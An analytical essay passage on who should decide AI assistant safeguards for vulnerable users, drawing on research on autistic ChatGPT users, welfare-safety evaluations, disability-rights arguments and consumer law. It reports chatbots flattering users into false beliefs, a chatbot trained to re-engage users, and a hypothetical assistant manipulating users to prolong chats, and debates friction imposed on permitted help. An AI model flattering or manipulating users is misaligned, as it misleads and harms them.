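The point about incentives doesn't depend on proving intent. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Maloney adds that companies can quietly drop voluntary promises, and that large AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Maloney proposes a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, along with published test results. Maloney is writing about minors, for whom paternalism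 is much less controversial, but companies have the same incentives with adult users.

These are good reasons not to give companies the final decision, but weaker reasons to give it to lawmakers or clinicians. Companies' profit motive doesn't imply that either group knows what autistic adults need, and it would also support giving disabled people's organisations a veto.

### "Safe for Whom?"

If companies shouldn't judge the safety of their own assistants, outsiders need a way to test whether those assistants are safe for particular people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test of "user welfare safety", which is roughly how safe advice is for the person who acts on it, given their circumstances.

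They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance and used AI models to turn them into general questions anybody might ask. Two researchers picked six questions for each of eight themes, including debt, home ownership, stress and caring for relatives. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models at the time, answered the questions without any information about who was asking.

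Another model, OpenAI's o3, then judged the answers. It scored each one from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how good the answer's warnings were. It did this once with no information about the user, and again with the profile of an invented user whose vulnerability was low, medium or high. The answers themselves stayed the same. These were the average scores:

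| Model and topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

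For highly vulnerable users, the typical answer's safety rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). This drop appeared in all three models on both topics, and an evaluator who imagines an average user will miss it.

Real users may disclose something about themselves, so a second experiment added one, three or five personal details to each question. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the details by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of AI models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. Disclosure helped, but even with five details the scores for highly vulnerable users rose only to nearly 4. The gap between the judge's scores with and without the profile shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, but was still about 1.3 or 1.4 points in health.

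Under o3's instructions for judging with a profile, highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggested, and users with low vulnerability might score a point higher. So up to half of the headline drop could come from the instructions. The gap that remained in finance after disclosure is smaller than the one-point allowance, so the instructions could account for all of it, but the gap in health is too large for that. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check the judge against human experts. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, especially for health, but its size is not well established.

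One of the worked examples from Kempermann and colleagues is convincing. A 17-year-old recovering from anorexia asks an ordinary question about losing weight and gets ordinary diet advice, with a warning about eating disorders only at the end. The other example, about an adult, is more debatable. James, a single father, earns $18,000 a year from gig work, has $3,500 of credit card debt and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model's answer includes putting the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues object that his card charges more interest than the account would pay, but the next step in the same answer is to pay off credit cards. They also worry that terms such as "Roth IRA" (a type of US retirement account) would overwhelm James into doing nothing. They may be right, but they are guessing what a man with a high school diploma can cope with, without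 anyone like James there to dispute it.

The profiles were written by people recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. These writers had to live in the US, hold a postgraduate degree and report professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. They invented clients at each level of vulnerability, following guidelines that listed money, social support, health and access to resources, and the researchers kept the 72 profiles they thought best. High vulnerability meant problems in several of these areas at once, so autism alone would not have qualified. The category was therefore defined by researchers and professionals, and people in those circumstances were not asked whether the profiles were accurate.

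The second experiment offers some evidence on whether users could have helped. Of the five details users said they would mention, an average of 4.5 were also in the professionals' top five for health questions, and 3.75 for finance questions. Kempermann and colleagues had expected a bigger difference between users and professionals. These users were not chosen for being vulnerable, but they evidently knew which facts about a person matter.

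### What autistic users say about ChatGPT

Autistic people have themselves described both the benefits and the risks. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used an AI model to filter out irrelevant posts, then analysed the remaining 3,984 for themes in what self-identified autistic users wrote.

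They found four kinds of benefit:

- **Translation:** users had ChatGPT soften blunt emails, or explain what a vague message from a colleague probably meant.
- **Getting started:** users who felt stuck typed in a jumble of tasks or thoughts and got back a plan.
- **Understanding themselves:** some found words for their experience, or first suspected they were autistic, by talking to ChatGPT.
- **Calming down:** one user wrote that they "just typed 'at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help'", and that it helped.

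The risks were validation of delusions or paranoia, loss of one's own voice, and distress at using a product whose environmental and social effects the user objected to. The posts describe the loss of voice most vividly. One user came to rely on ChatGPT so heavily that they could not send an email without it. They called this "the ultimate masking", where masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in.

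Ma and colleagues recorded 239 codes (short labels for points in the posts) for benefits and 50 for risks, 18 of which concerned delusion. These are counts of codes, not people, so they can't be used to estimate how many autistic users come to harm. The researchers could not verify anyone's diagnosis, and public posts leave out most people who do not speak or who need a lot of support. Someone having a delusion is also unlikely to describe it as one in a post.

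The evidence on delusion is weaker than the label suggests. Most of the posts that Ma and colleagues quote under it are warnings to other users, such as "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you." The people quoted are distinguishing emotional validation from factual confirmation, yet Ma and colleagues argue that the danger lies in autistic users' inability to do so.

One of their proposed remedies, "beneficial friction", has a similar problem. An assistant would require autistic users to outline a task before helping with it, so that they don't lose the skill of planning. But the second group of users valued not having to outline when they were stuck, and this would take that away. Imposing the requirement on an adult who understands the trade-off and still wants the help would be hard paternalism. The researchers plan to interview autistic people before going further, and whether they would want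 this requirement looks like a good first question.

### Who needs protecting, and who should decide

Most of this evidence supports safeguards for everyone. Irwin is autistic and Brooks had no history of mental illness, yet ChatGPT's flattery led both to believe they had made world-changing discoveries. The classifiers that Adler used examine the chatbot's messages, so they work without anyone knowing the user's diagnosis. Lines's lawyers say that the baseline protections they wanted would have protected all consumers. Their complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), describes a response that would be sensible for any user. In October 2025, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, Lines asked to speak with God and the chatbot declined to impersonate a divine being.

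Safeguards that apply to everyone must place little burden on people who are fine. Suppose a detector for psychosis and mania caught every real case among 800 million weekly users and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest. It would find 560,000 people in trouble and interrupt about 8 million who were not, roughly 14 false alarms for each real case. Being honest with every user about physics, or about what the product can do, causes no false alarms.

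The best argument for protecting a named group, made in Lines's complaint, is about equality more than care. California requires businesses to consider disabled people when they offer a service to the public. According to the complaint, a product that is much more dangerous for people with bipolar disorder denies them full and equal service. On this view, a safeguard is more like a wheelchair ramp than a guardian. The complaint also cites clinical research that found religious delusions in 15% to 33% of manic episodes, so a user's sudden religious grandiosity and disclosed bipolar disorder should together raise more concern than either would alone.

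For autism, the comparable evidence is one set of allegations and 18 codes from social media posts, with no non-autistic comparison group. This is enough to justify including autistic people when testing for flattery and false agreement, but not treating an autistic adult more cautiously before anything has gone wrong. *Safe for Whom?* doesn't justify that caution either, because it supports considering a person's debts, health and isolation together.

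Deciding for a group without consulting it is the hardest part of this approach to defend, and the best defence is urgency. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic" and said it was reversing it. Nobody should have to convene a panel before withdrawing a change like that. But emergency measures can be temporary, like stopping the person crossing the bridge. Five months passed between Irwin's first hospital stay and the October update. OpenAI consulted physicians in dozens of countries on its later safeguards, so it had time to consult some autistic users too.

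A better reply from defenders of expert rules is that consultation misses people who have died and most of those who are very ill. Clinicians have treated some of these people and can describe what they needed. I think this is a strong reason to give clinicians a large role, though not to exclude everyone else. I also think it is a strong reason to exempt a few rules, such as the refusal to give instructions for suicide, from any vote.

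Impaired choice doesn't justify leaving them out either, because the impairment usually passes. Irwin, Lines and Brooks have all since described what went wrong, and Lines is publicly asking for better protection as a disabled man. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. According to Adler, the first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called him.

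## The disability studies case against protection imposed without consultation

Disability studies is an academic field that treats disability as a social and political matter as well as a medical one. Its scholars, and the activists they draw on, object when experts and lawmakers design safeguards for disabled people without involving disabled people. Their four main arguments are that leaving people out of decisions about their own lives is unjust, that outsiders often misjudge those lives, that protection has often served to exclude and confine people, and that designers build their assumptions about disability into what they make. These arguments are largely independent, so the others can hold even if one fails.

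### The duty to consult

James Charlton, an American disability activist, used the disability movement's slogan, "Nothing about us without us", as the title of a 1998 book. He took it to mean that disabled people should have control as well as a voice, which is more than being asked for an opinion.

The argument from justice doesn't depend on results. If clinicians wrote a perfect crisis message, autistic adults could still object that they had no part in the decision, much as people without a vote can object to a well-run government.

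International law makes some of this a duty. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, in decisions on issues relating to them. The committee that monitors the treaty explains what it expects in the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 7* (2018):

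- Consultation should start early, and governments should treat it as a mandatory step before they approve a law or policy.
- The duty covers general laws as well as disability laws. If an authority thinks a disputed measure needs no consultation, it has to prove that the measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately.
- On issues directly related to disabled people, authorities should give priority to the organisations' views, and must explain afterwards how they considered those views.
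- Disabled people must lead, direct and govern the organisations, and make up a clear majority of the members.

The last requirement excludes charities and service providers that speak on disabled people's behalf, because these organisations may put their own interests first. Families' organisations can take part, but the Committee wants relatives to help disabled people speak for themselves.

China has ratified the Convention. Its rules on companion chatbots require every adult user to supply a contact whom the provider may have to alert, which probably affects people with mental health problems more than others. The Committee expects authorities to seek out disabled people's organisations, so an open call for comments would not meet its standard. The EU came closer to that standard with the AI Act, since the European Disability Forum could at least argue its case.

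The obvious reply is that Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds governments, not companies. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so OpenAI broke no treaty when it appointed an expert council without a disabled people's organisation. The article also gives these organisations no veto, so a government can consult them, explain why it disagrees and go ahead.

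A company may still have a moral duty to consult when it decides when hundreds of millions of people get a crisis line instead of an answer. People normally expect some say over that kind of power, though not over ordinary business decisions such as a shop's opening hours. OpenAI seems to partly recognize this, since it cites the breadth of its influence as a reason not to impose its own morality on users.

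It is also unclear who could speak for autistic adults in general. The Committee concedes that umbrella organisations cannot represent individuals, because they often know too little about each person's circumstances. This makes consultation harder, but a company does not solve the problem by consulting nobody.

### What outsiders misjudge

The argument from knowledge is more practical. It holds that experts who don't ask disabled people will get things wrong, however good their intentions.

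The philosopher Miranda Fricker supplied the usual vocabulary in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Testimonial injustice happens when a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Suppose the user who wrote "I can't do this any more" explains that they mean the job, but the assistant keeps suggesting crisis lines because it remembers that they are autistic. The assistant is then treating the diagnosis as a reason to doubt what they say about themselves.

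Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, happens when people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because society lacks the concepts for it. For example, it is hard for autistic people to complain that a writing tool encourages masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in, if they have no word for it. A designer who has never heard of masking will notice only that the tool made the email more polite.

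The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully describes a related mistake, in which non-disabled people notice that a disabled person is vulnerable in one respect and assume that the person is vulnerable in general. An autistic adult may need help interpreting a manager's vague message but still be able to judge whether four months of savings will last until the next job.

The best reply is that people can know their own lives well without knowing other people's, or what a crisis does to their own judgement. Jacob Irwin was certain that he had found a way to travel faster than light. An autistic adult who has never been suicidal doesn't know from experience what helps someone who is. Finding out how many real emergencies a detector misses requires counting them, because nobody can tell from their own experience.

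The argument for consultation is strong on questions autistic users can answer from experience, such as how they write when exhausted, how a false alarm harms them, and whether a direct question about suicide feels insulting or helpful. It is weak on how often a safeguard saves a life, because a company can learn much less about that from their experience.

### A history of exclusion and confinement

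Disabled people also have historical reasons to distrust protection. Newman-Griffis and colleagues link the medical view of disability to harms that range from eugenics to unnecessary medical interventions. Institutions often said they were confining people for their own good, and confinement has not ended. In 2015, experts convened by the UN's Special Rapporteur on disability rights reaffirmed an absolute prohibition on depriving people of their liberty because of an actual or perceived disability, according to her report to the UN Human Rights Council. In the US state of Georgia, disabled people were still being institutionalised after nearly 15 years of federal oversight, KFF Health News reported.

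This history is a weak objection to showing a crisis line, which does not confine anyone. It is a stronger reason to worry about safeguards that let other people make the user's decisions, such as a compulsory guardian contact. It also suggests watching for labels that begin as a reason to care for people and become a reason to exclude them. Research ethics is the most useful precedent here, because the professions involved later changed their rules.

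### How research ethics changed its definition

US regulators wrote the rules on vulnerable research subjects in response to real abuse. From the 1950s, researchers at Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. After this and other scandals, regulators required the committees that approve research to take special care with people who might be unable to refuse. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants, came to list "handicapped" and "mentally disabled" people as vulnerable, along with children, prisoners and pregnant women.

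CIOMS, an international council that issues ethical guidelines for medical research, took a similar approach. Its *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research Involving Human Subjects*, replaced in 2016, had a part headed "Vulnerable groups", with a separate guideline on people with mental or behavioural disorders.

This gave researchers an incentive to leave disabled people out. Including them required extra justification and risked blame if something went wrong, and researchers could describe excluding them as protection. But if nobody with an intellectual disability takes part in a drug trial, doctors will prescribe the drug to such patients without knowing how it affects them.

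It is hard to say how many people the label itself excluded, since cost, convenience and the difficulty of getting consent also kept disabled people out of studies. Changes to the CIOMS guidelines provide some indirect evidence. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016) reports that the guidelines no longer label whole classes of people as vulnerable, and that they put more emphasis on the need for a good scientific reason to exclude people. Such a change would have been pointless if unjustified exclusion had been rare.

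In its account of the *Revision process*, CIOMS says that recent publications had reached a consensus against applying vulnerability to entire groups, so its working group looked for relevant characteristics instead. But the title of Guideline 15 in CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* still refers to "vulnerable persons and groups".

The revised Common Rule, which took effect in January 2019, made a similar change. Simmons University (2019) told its researchers that "handicapped" people and pregnant women were no longer on the list of vulnerable subjects, and that "individuals with impaired decision-making capacity" had replaced "mentally disabled". PRIM&R, an American association of research ethics professionals, points out that all three of the rule's passages on vulnerable subjects now specify vulnerability to coercion or undue influence.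 Two of them previously did not specify what the subjects were vulnerable to. According to Slippery Rock University's *Revisions of Existing Terms* (2019), the official reasoning is that such pressure can affect a person's ability to make an informed decision.

This idea is close to soft paternalism. Under it, an ethics committee has no grounds to treat an autistic adult with a steady job as vulnerable just because of the diagnosis, but it might well worry about a student with no diagnosis whose professor is running the study. AI companies could borrow the idea by writing down, for each safeguard, what they assume its users are vulnerable to. For example, designers can test whether some autistic users take a chatbot's praise literally, but they can do very little with the general claim that autistic users are vulnerable.

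In *CIOMS guidelines remain conservative about vulnerability and social justice*, Ho (2017) argues that the new guidelines still fixate on voluntariness and preventing harm, and could do more to examine the situations and social structures that expose people to harm.

Defenders of expert rules can also reasonably cite this precedent. CIOMS itself says the change came from the academic literature, so the professions were able to correct themselves. But they were slow. Regulators adopted the Common Rule in 1991 and did not publish the revision until 2017, too late to help people whom studies had turned away in the meantime.

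### Assumptions built into systems

The argument from design concerns choices that nobody thinks of as being about disability. Newman-Griffis and colleagues divide the early design of an AI system into four elements, and argue that bias can enter at each one even when every choice looks harmless by itself. Their examples are from healthcare and government benefits, but the same elements apply to a tool that detects crises in conversations:

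- **Scope:** does the tool look for suicide risk only, or for distress in general?
- **Data:** whose messages did it learn from, and who decided which of them showed distress?
- **Use:** what happens when it triggers, and does a person check first?
- **Operational definition:** which words or patterns count as a sign?

The third question matters a lot for false alarms. A detector that catches more real cases will usually also flag more people who are fine. Newman-Griffis and colleagues think this can be acceptable in a tool that gathers evidence for a benefits claim, because a human reviewer can discard irrelevant items more easily than notice missing ones. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact, trained staff likewise review a case before anyone alerts the contact. An automatic crisis message goes straight to the user, who has to judge whether it is relevant, so autistic people will have to do this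 more often if their messages trigger it more often.

Other technologies have left disabled people with extra work. Gloves that translate sign language put the burden on Deaf people to adapt to hearing people, who could also learn other ways to communicate. Tools that teach autistic people to recognise emotions tend to treat non-autistic expressions as correct. Liz Jackson, a disabled designer, uses the term "disability dongles" for unwanted inventions like these, which may be clever and well meant but solve problems that disabled people did not have.

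Aimi Hamraie and Kelly Fritsch propose disability-led design as the alternative. They call it "crip technoscience", reclaiming an old insult. They argue that disabled people are designers and experts in their own right, and that technology should not aim to make them resemble everyone else. Newman-Griffis and colleagues adopt this approach.

However, the paper analyses imaginary systems. It shows how a different definition of disability could lead to a different product, but it can't show that disability-led teams build safeguards with fewer false alarms or missed emergencies. Disabled designers have assumptions too, and one with chronic pain may know little about autism. The paper also warns against treating disability as uniform.

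A company could also find some of these faults without giving anyone new powers, by comparing false alarms for autistic and non-autistic writers. But someone has to think of that comparison first, and the people most likely to think of it are those who keep receiving the wrong message.

### A hard case: who writes facilitated messages

The critique is easy to accept when experts exclude people and also get things wrong. Facilitated communication is a harder case, because many disabled people felt excluded from a decision that strong evidence supported.

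In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a person who speaks little or not at all while the person points to letters. The helper was originally meant to withdraw this support as the person improved, according to *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which argues for reconsidering the method. In the rapid prompting method, the helper holds the letter board and gives prompts, usually without touching the person. Spelling to Communicate is a close variant.

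In August 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech therapists, took positions on facilitated communication and rapid prompting. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication* (2018) calls the first "a discredited technique that should not be used". ASHA was milder about rapid prompting, which it did not recommend because users come to depend on the prompts and scientific support is lacking (*A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM*). ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* (2018) applies the same position to Spelling to Communicate and other variants.

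The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2018), an American organisation run by autistic people, had objected to the drafts that July. It takes no position on particular methods. It complained that in 2017 ASHA had refused to let it speak to the committee or learn the members' names, and that the committee had never consulted people who used these methods, including those who had gone on to type independently.

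ASHA replies that it opened the statement to comment from all interested parties, and that disabled people were among those who responded. In its *ASAN Response To ASHA Position Statements*, the Network acknowledges that nonspeaking autistic people sent in comments but says ASHA did not develop its positions "in collaboration with self-advocates". The two sides mostly agree that ASHA consulted people, but the Network wanted something closer to co-design.

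The committee also included members who had already formed opinions on the subject. Two of them, Ralf Schlosser and Bronwyn Hemsley, had led the recent reviews that the statement relied on. This is normal for expert committees, since experts have usually published on their subject, but it made an outside view more valuable.

#### The evidence on facilitated communication

In 1992 lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist who later joined ASHA's committee, to examine a 16-year-old autistic girl. Through a facilitator, she had apparently accused her father and brother of sexual abuse. Shane showed the girl and the facilitator pictures separately, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and asked the girl to type what she saw. Every correct answer matched what the facilitator had been shown, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *An autism breakthrough,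 or an illusion?* (2026).

Dozens of experiments in the 1990s reached the same conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism*. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review, assessed who was writing using only experiments, and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". The facilitators need not be lying, because people can steer a hand without knowing it, as with a Ouija board. The harms include false accusations of abuse, and years in which a person does not learn a way of communicating that works.

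There is some contrary evidence. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users influence the style of what appears, but they could do that without deciding what the message says. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, used motion sensors to study a single case, and concede that most controlled studies failed to confirm that autistic participants authored the messages. Neither paper outweighs decades of blinded tests.

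#### The evidence on the newer methods

The evidence on rapid prompting and Spelling to Communicate is much thinner. In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) found no studies that could show who wrote the messages. They started with 5,856 publications, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. They advise people to stop using the methods until such studies exist, because the methods closely resemble facilitated communication.

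ASHA has since overstated this finding. In its *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026), it told a federal autism committee that controlled research on facilitator-dependent methods already exists and has failed to show that the disabled person is the author, citing the review that had found no qualifying studies. The claim is fair for facilitated communication, but the newer methods have mostly gone untested. The founders of both refuse to take part in controlled tests, on the grounds that the tests put disabled people under stress to prove themselves. The closest to an exception is a small study that found no sign of authentic communication, which its authors withdrew before publication in 2018 because of a dispute over consent.

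Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, says the review's criteria unfairly excluded other kinds of evidence, including his own 2020 eye-tracking study. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (2026), Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues call for more research but not for more blinded picture tests.

Soma Mukhopadhyay, who devised rapid prompting, estimates that around 15 of the thousands of people she has trained have learned to type alone. These cases show that some nonspeaking people have far more language than anyone assumed, but they are very weak evidence of who is writing when someone who cannot type alone spells out a sentence.

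#### Why testimony cannot settle it

In September 2026 the Autistic Self Advocacy Network published *Why Wouldn't You Try It?*, an essay by Gregory Tino, who had gone without reliable speech for 24 years. The essay, which was produced using Spelling to Communicate, credits the method with saving his life "in every sense of the word".

If Tino is the author, dismissing the essay because of how he communicates would be a clear case of the injustice Fricker describes. But accepting it would attribute someone else's words to him if a helper is steering the letters. Amy Lutz, a historian with a profoundly autistic son, told KFF Health News that spelling turns someone like him into "a puppet". Both sides are trying to stop other people from speaking for disabled people. The knowledge argument for listening to the person concerned doesn't help when the dispute is about whose words they are.

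Whether ASHA's position is paternalistic also depends on who writes the messages. If the facilitator does, warning therapists against the method overrides no choice that the disabled person has expressed through it, but if the disabled person does, the warning may take away their only means of objecting.

#### What the Network got right

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network objected to the evidence as well as the process. It argued that a lack of studies does not show that a method fails, which is a fair point about rapid prompting but not about facilitated communication. It also argued that no other communication support has passed blinded tests. That argument is weaker for a tablet that someone operates alone, because no helper could be the author, but it has some force for accepted techniques that rely on a partner.

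The Network mainly asked for each person to be assessed individually, and the two sides are closer on this than they sound. In 2026 ASHA said it supports letter boards when the people involved can "clearly verify authorship". David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, told The Transmitter that blinded tests with enough participants would show whom the methods work for. People who once spelled with a helper and now type alone could advise on how to make such tests less frightening, since nobody could doubt that the advice was theirs.

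Former users could also have told ASHA's committee what happens to someone who loses facilitated communication. According to the Network, schools were already citing the draft statement to refuse students support, and some students had to change districts or leave school. A committee that had worked with former users might have reached the same view of the method but planned its withdrawal better.

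### What follows from a faulty process

ASHA was right about facilitated communication, however it treated the Network, and the picture tests would have come out the same whoever sat on the committee. But ASHA lacked good evidence on rapid prompting and had to decide how cautious to be. Decisions like that depend more on values, such as how to weigh the risk of attributing words to someone who didn't write them against the risk of taking away a person's real means of communication, so the absence of the affected people matters more.

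Consultation does not guarantee a sound result either. In 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed two people who communicate by assisted spelling to the federal autism committee. The committee's draft plan that July said people should not have to wait for completed randomised trials before using a communication method. This time ASHA felt left out, and complained that part of the plan did not appear to reflect "substantive input" from speech therapists. The new members gave more influence to nonspeaking people, or perhaps to their helpers, but they could not supply the missing experiments.

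This dispute doesn't excuse AI companies from consulting disabled users. When an autistic adult types to an assistant alone, there is no doubt about who is speaking, so a company can ask such users what they think of its crisis messages. If it never did, they have a legitimate complaint about how it made the safeguard. To show that the safeguard itself is wrong, they also need evidence about how it affects the people who receive it. OpenAI's rule against giving instructions for suicide, for example, is a good rule even though OpenAI doesn't appear to have developed it with disabled people's organisations.

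## The case for locating vulnerability in situations and products

The flattery that misled Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks did not depend on a diagnosis. Some legal scholars and bioethicists would look for vulnerability in the circumstances that put a person at risk, and in the product features that create or exploit those circumstances. They think it is a mistake to begin by asking which people are vulnerable, whether clinicians or disabled people give the answer. Three theories support this view, and they vary in how much they emphasize differences between people.

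### Everyone is vulnerable

The legal theorist Martha Fineman has argued since *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that everyone is vulnerable, not just particular groups. Everyone has a body that can fall ill, get injured and grow old, so everyone depends on other people and on institutions. *Vulnerability and Social Justice* (Fineman, 2019) adds that people who care for others become dependent too, because they need money, time and services to do it. Fineman objects to the usual practice of grouping children and some elderly or disabled people into "vulnerable populations" because it stigmatises them as needing protection or lacking capacity.

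Suppose a parent who has barely slept for a week asks an assistant at three in the morning whether a baby's fever is dangerous. No list of vulnerable users includes this parent, who is nonetheless exhausted, frightened and likely to act on the answer. A designer who followed Fineman would make the assistant reliable enough by default for a person in that state, and a government would also have to ask why the parent had nobody better to call.

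Fineman, however, thinks the law "unduly valorizes individual liberty and choice", and she wants a more active state. Her theory avoids the insult of singling people out, but it doesn't limit how far protection may go. A government could even cite it to support a rule that nobody may use an AI assistant without naming an emergency contact. Mill would have objected to such a rule even more strongly because it covered everyone.

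### Layers instead of labels

The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna pays more attention to differences between people. In *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), an interview for the podcast Just Emergencies, she explains that being a woman does not make anyone vulnerable. But a woman with an unwanted pregnancy gains a "layer" of vulnerability if her country does not let her end it, as was the case in Argentina when Luna gave the interview. Poverty would add another layer. People can gain and lose layers, and those with more of them are more vulnerable.

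Luna treats layers as dispositions, which do harm only when something triggers them. Health workers had a layer of vulnerability to Covid-19, for example, and a lack of protective equipment triggered it. Some layers also cascade, meaning that they worsen existing vulnerabilities or create new ones. Luna would have policymakers

- identify the layers,
- find out what triggers them and which ones cascade,
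- rank them by how harmful and how probable they are, and
- remove or reduce them, and help people to do so themselves.

For the autistic user who writes "I can't do this any more" late at night, exhaustion would probably count as a layer, and so would having nobody else to talk to at that hour. Autism would not automatically count. If the user has no savings and is tempted to resign on the spot, an assistant that calls this a brave decision could be the trigger. A cascade might follow in which they lose their income, then their flat, and end up relying on the assistant for company. A designer can remove the trigger by making the assistant mention the risks honestly, which requires no diagnosis.

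A safeguard can also add a layer of vulnerability. If this user learns from needless crisis messages never to mention feeling low, they will get less help when they are in danger.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of judgement. Luna rejects fixed classifications and says that people have to do "the difficult work of thinking; thinking through each situation". *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which applies Luna's framework to the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, also warns that relying on a fixed taxonomy encourages box-ticking. An ethics committee can consider each study individually, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has to write general rules or let the model judge each conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly leaves the judgement to the model. This is flexible, but users can't easily find out why they got a cautious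 answer.

### Vulnerability that products create

EU consumer law has traditionally assessed sales practices by imagining an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and careful. The exception is for practices likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that this distinction no longer works online, where a company can discover almost anyone's weak points and adjust its product to them. They call the result digital vulnerability, and say that it has three features:

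- It is architectural, because companies can keep testing and changing an interface until it produces the behaviour they want.
- It is relational, because the longer someone uses a service, the more the company knows about them and the harder it becomes to leave.
- It depends on data, so a lack of privacy makes it worse.

Their main examples are health apps and the game Pokémon Go, whose developer could study how people played and adjust its offers to sell more virtual items. Writing before the release of ChatGPT, they also mention chatbots and virtual assistants, which gain the power to persuade users by learning about them. *The risk of digital defencelessness arising from generative artificial intelligence* (Martín y Ladera, Martínez-Ruiz and Araque-Hontangas, 2026) raises a similar concern about assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to which people now confide intimate thoughts.

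Suppose a company tests two ways for its assistant to end a conversation. One version says goodnight, and the other hints that it has something important left to say about the user's manager. The second keeps people talking longer, so the company adopts it. The assistant then uses its memory to track what works on each user, finds that one responds especially well to hints about being undervalued at work, and starts using more of them. Nobody at the company had to know whether this user was autistic, or intend to harm anyone.

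*The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (Galli and Novelli, 2024) argues that every interaction between a person and an AI system involves some vulnerability, and that how much depends on the system's design. It also notes that the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities leaves unclear whether the system must have information about the weakness. An advertising system that finds people in financial trouble and shows them payday loans uses such information, but a system that recommends expensive treatments to everyone, including people who cannot afford them, does not. Flattery can work like the second system, since an assistant that praises everyone's ideas about physics will harm some people without having identified them. A rule about the flattery itself would apply whether or not the assistant had information about a user's weakness.

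### What this would change in an assistant

All three theories support safeguards that apply to every user and require no diagnosis. Limits on flattery are probably the best example, because honesty restricts nobody's choices. These limits should cover false agreement but not kindness, because some autistic users value ChatGPT's help in calming down.

A clear refusal to manipulate people is about as easy to defend. If a business tells its assistant to plead with customers who want to cancel, the assistant should refuse, whoever the customer is. Hardly anyone wants a product to make them feel guilty for leaving, and a customer who does could presumably ask for it.

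Break reminders are harder to get right. A reminder that appears after two hours and can be dismissed is like a warning label, but it may break the concentration of someone who has finally started a benefits form they were dreading. An assistant that stopped working for half an hour would impose hard paternalism on every adult who wanted to continue. An off switch solves most of these problems, but not for people too tired to look for it.

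The same issue arises in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the old directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, but Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. A sensible compromise for break reminders is to have them on by default and make them easy to turn off.

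Europeans also disagree about how far the law should go in treating everyone as vulnerable. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), wanted to redefine the average consumer to reflect "all consumers' potential vulnerability online". The think tank CERRE, in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), saw no need for a fundamental revision and proposed writing recent court decisions into the new law's recitals instead.

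#### Closeness is not the same as harm

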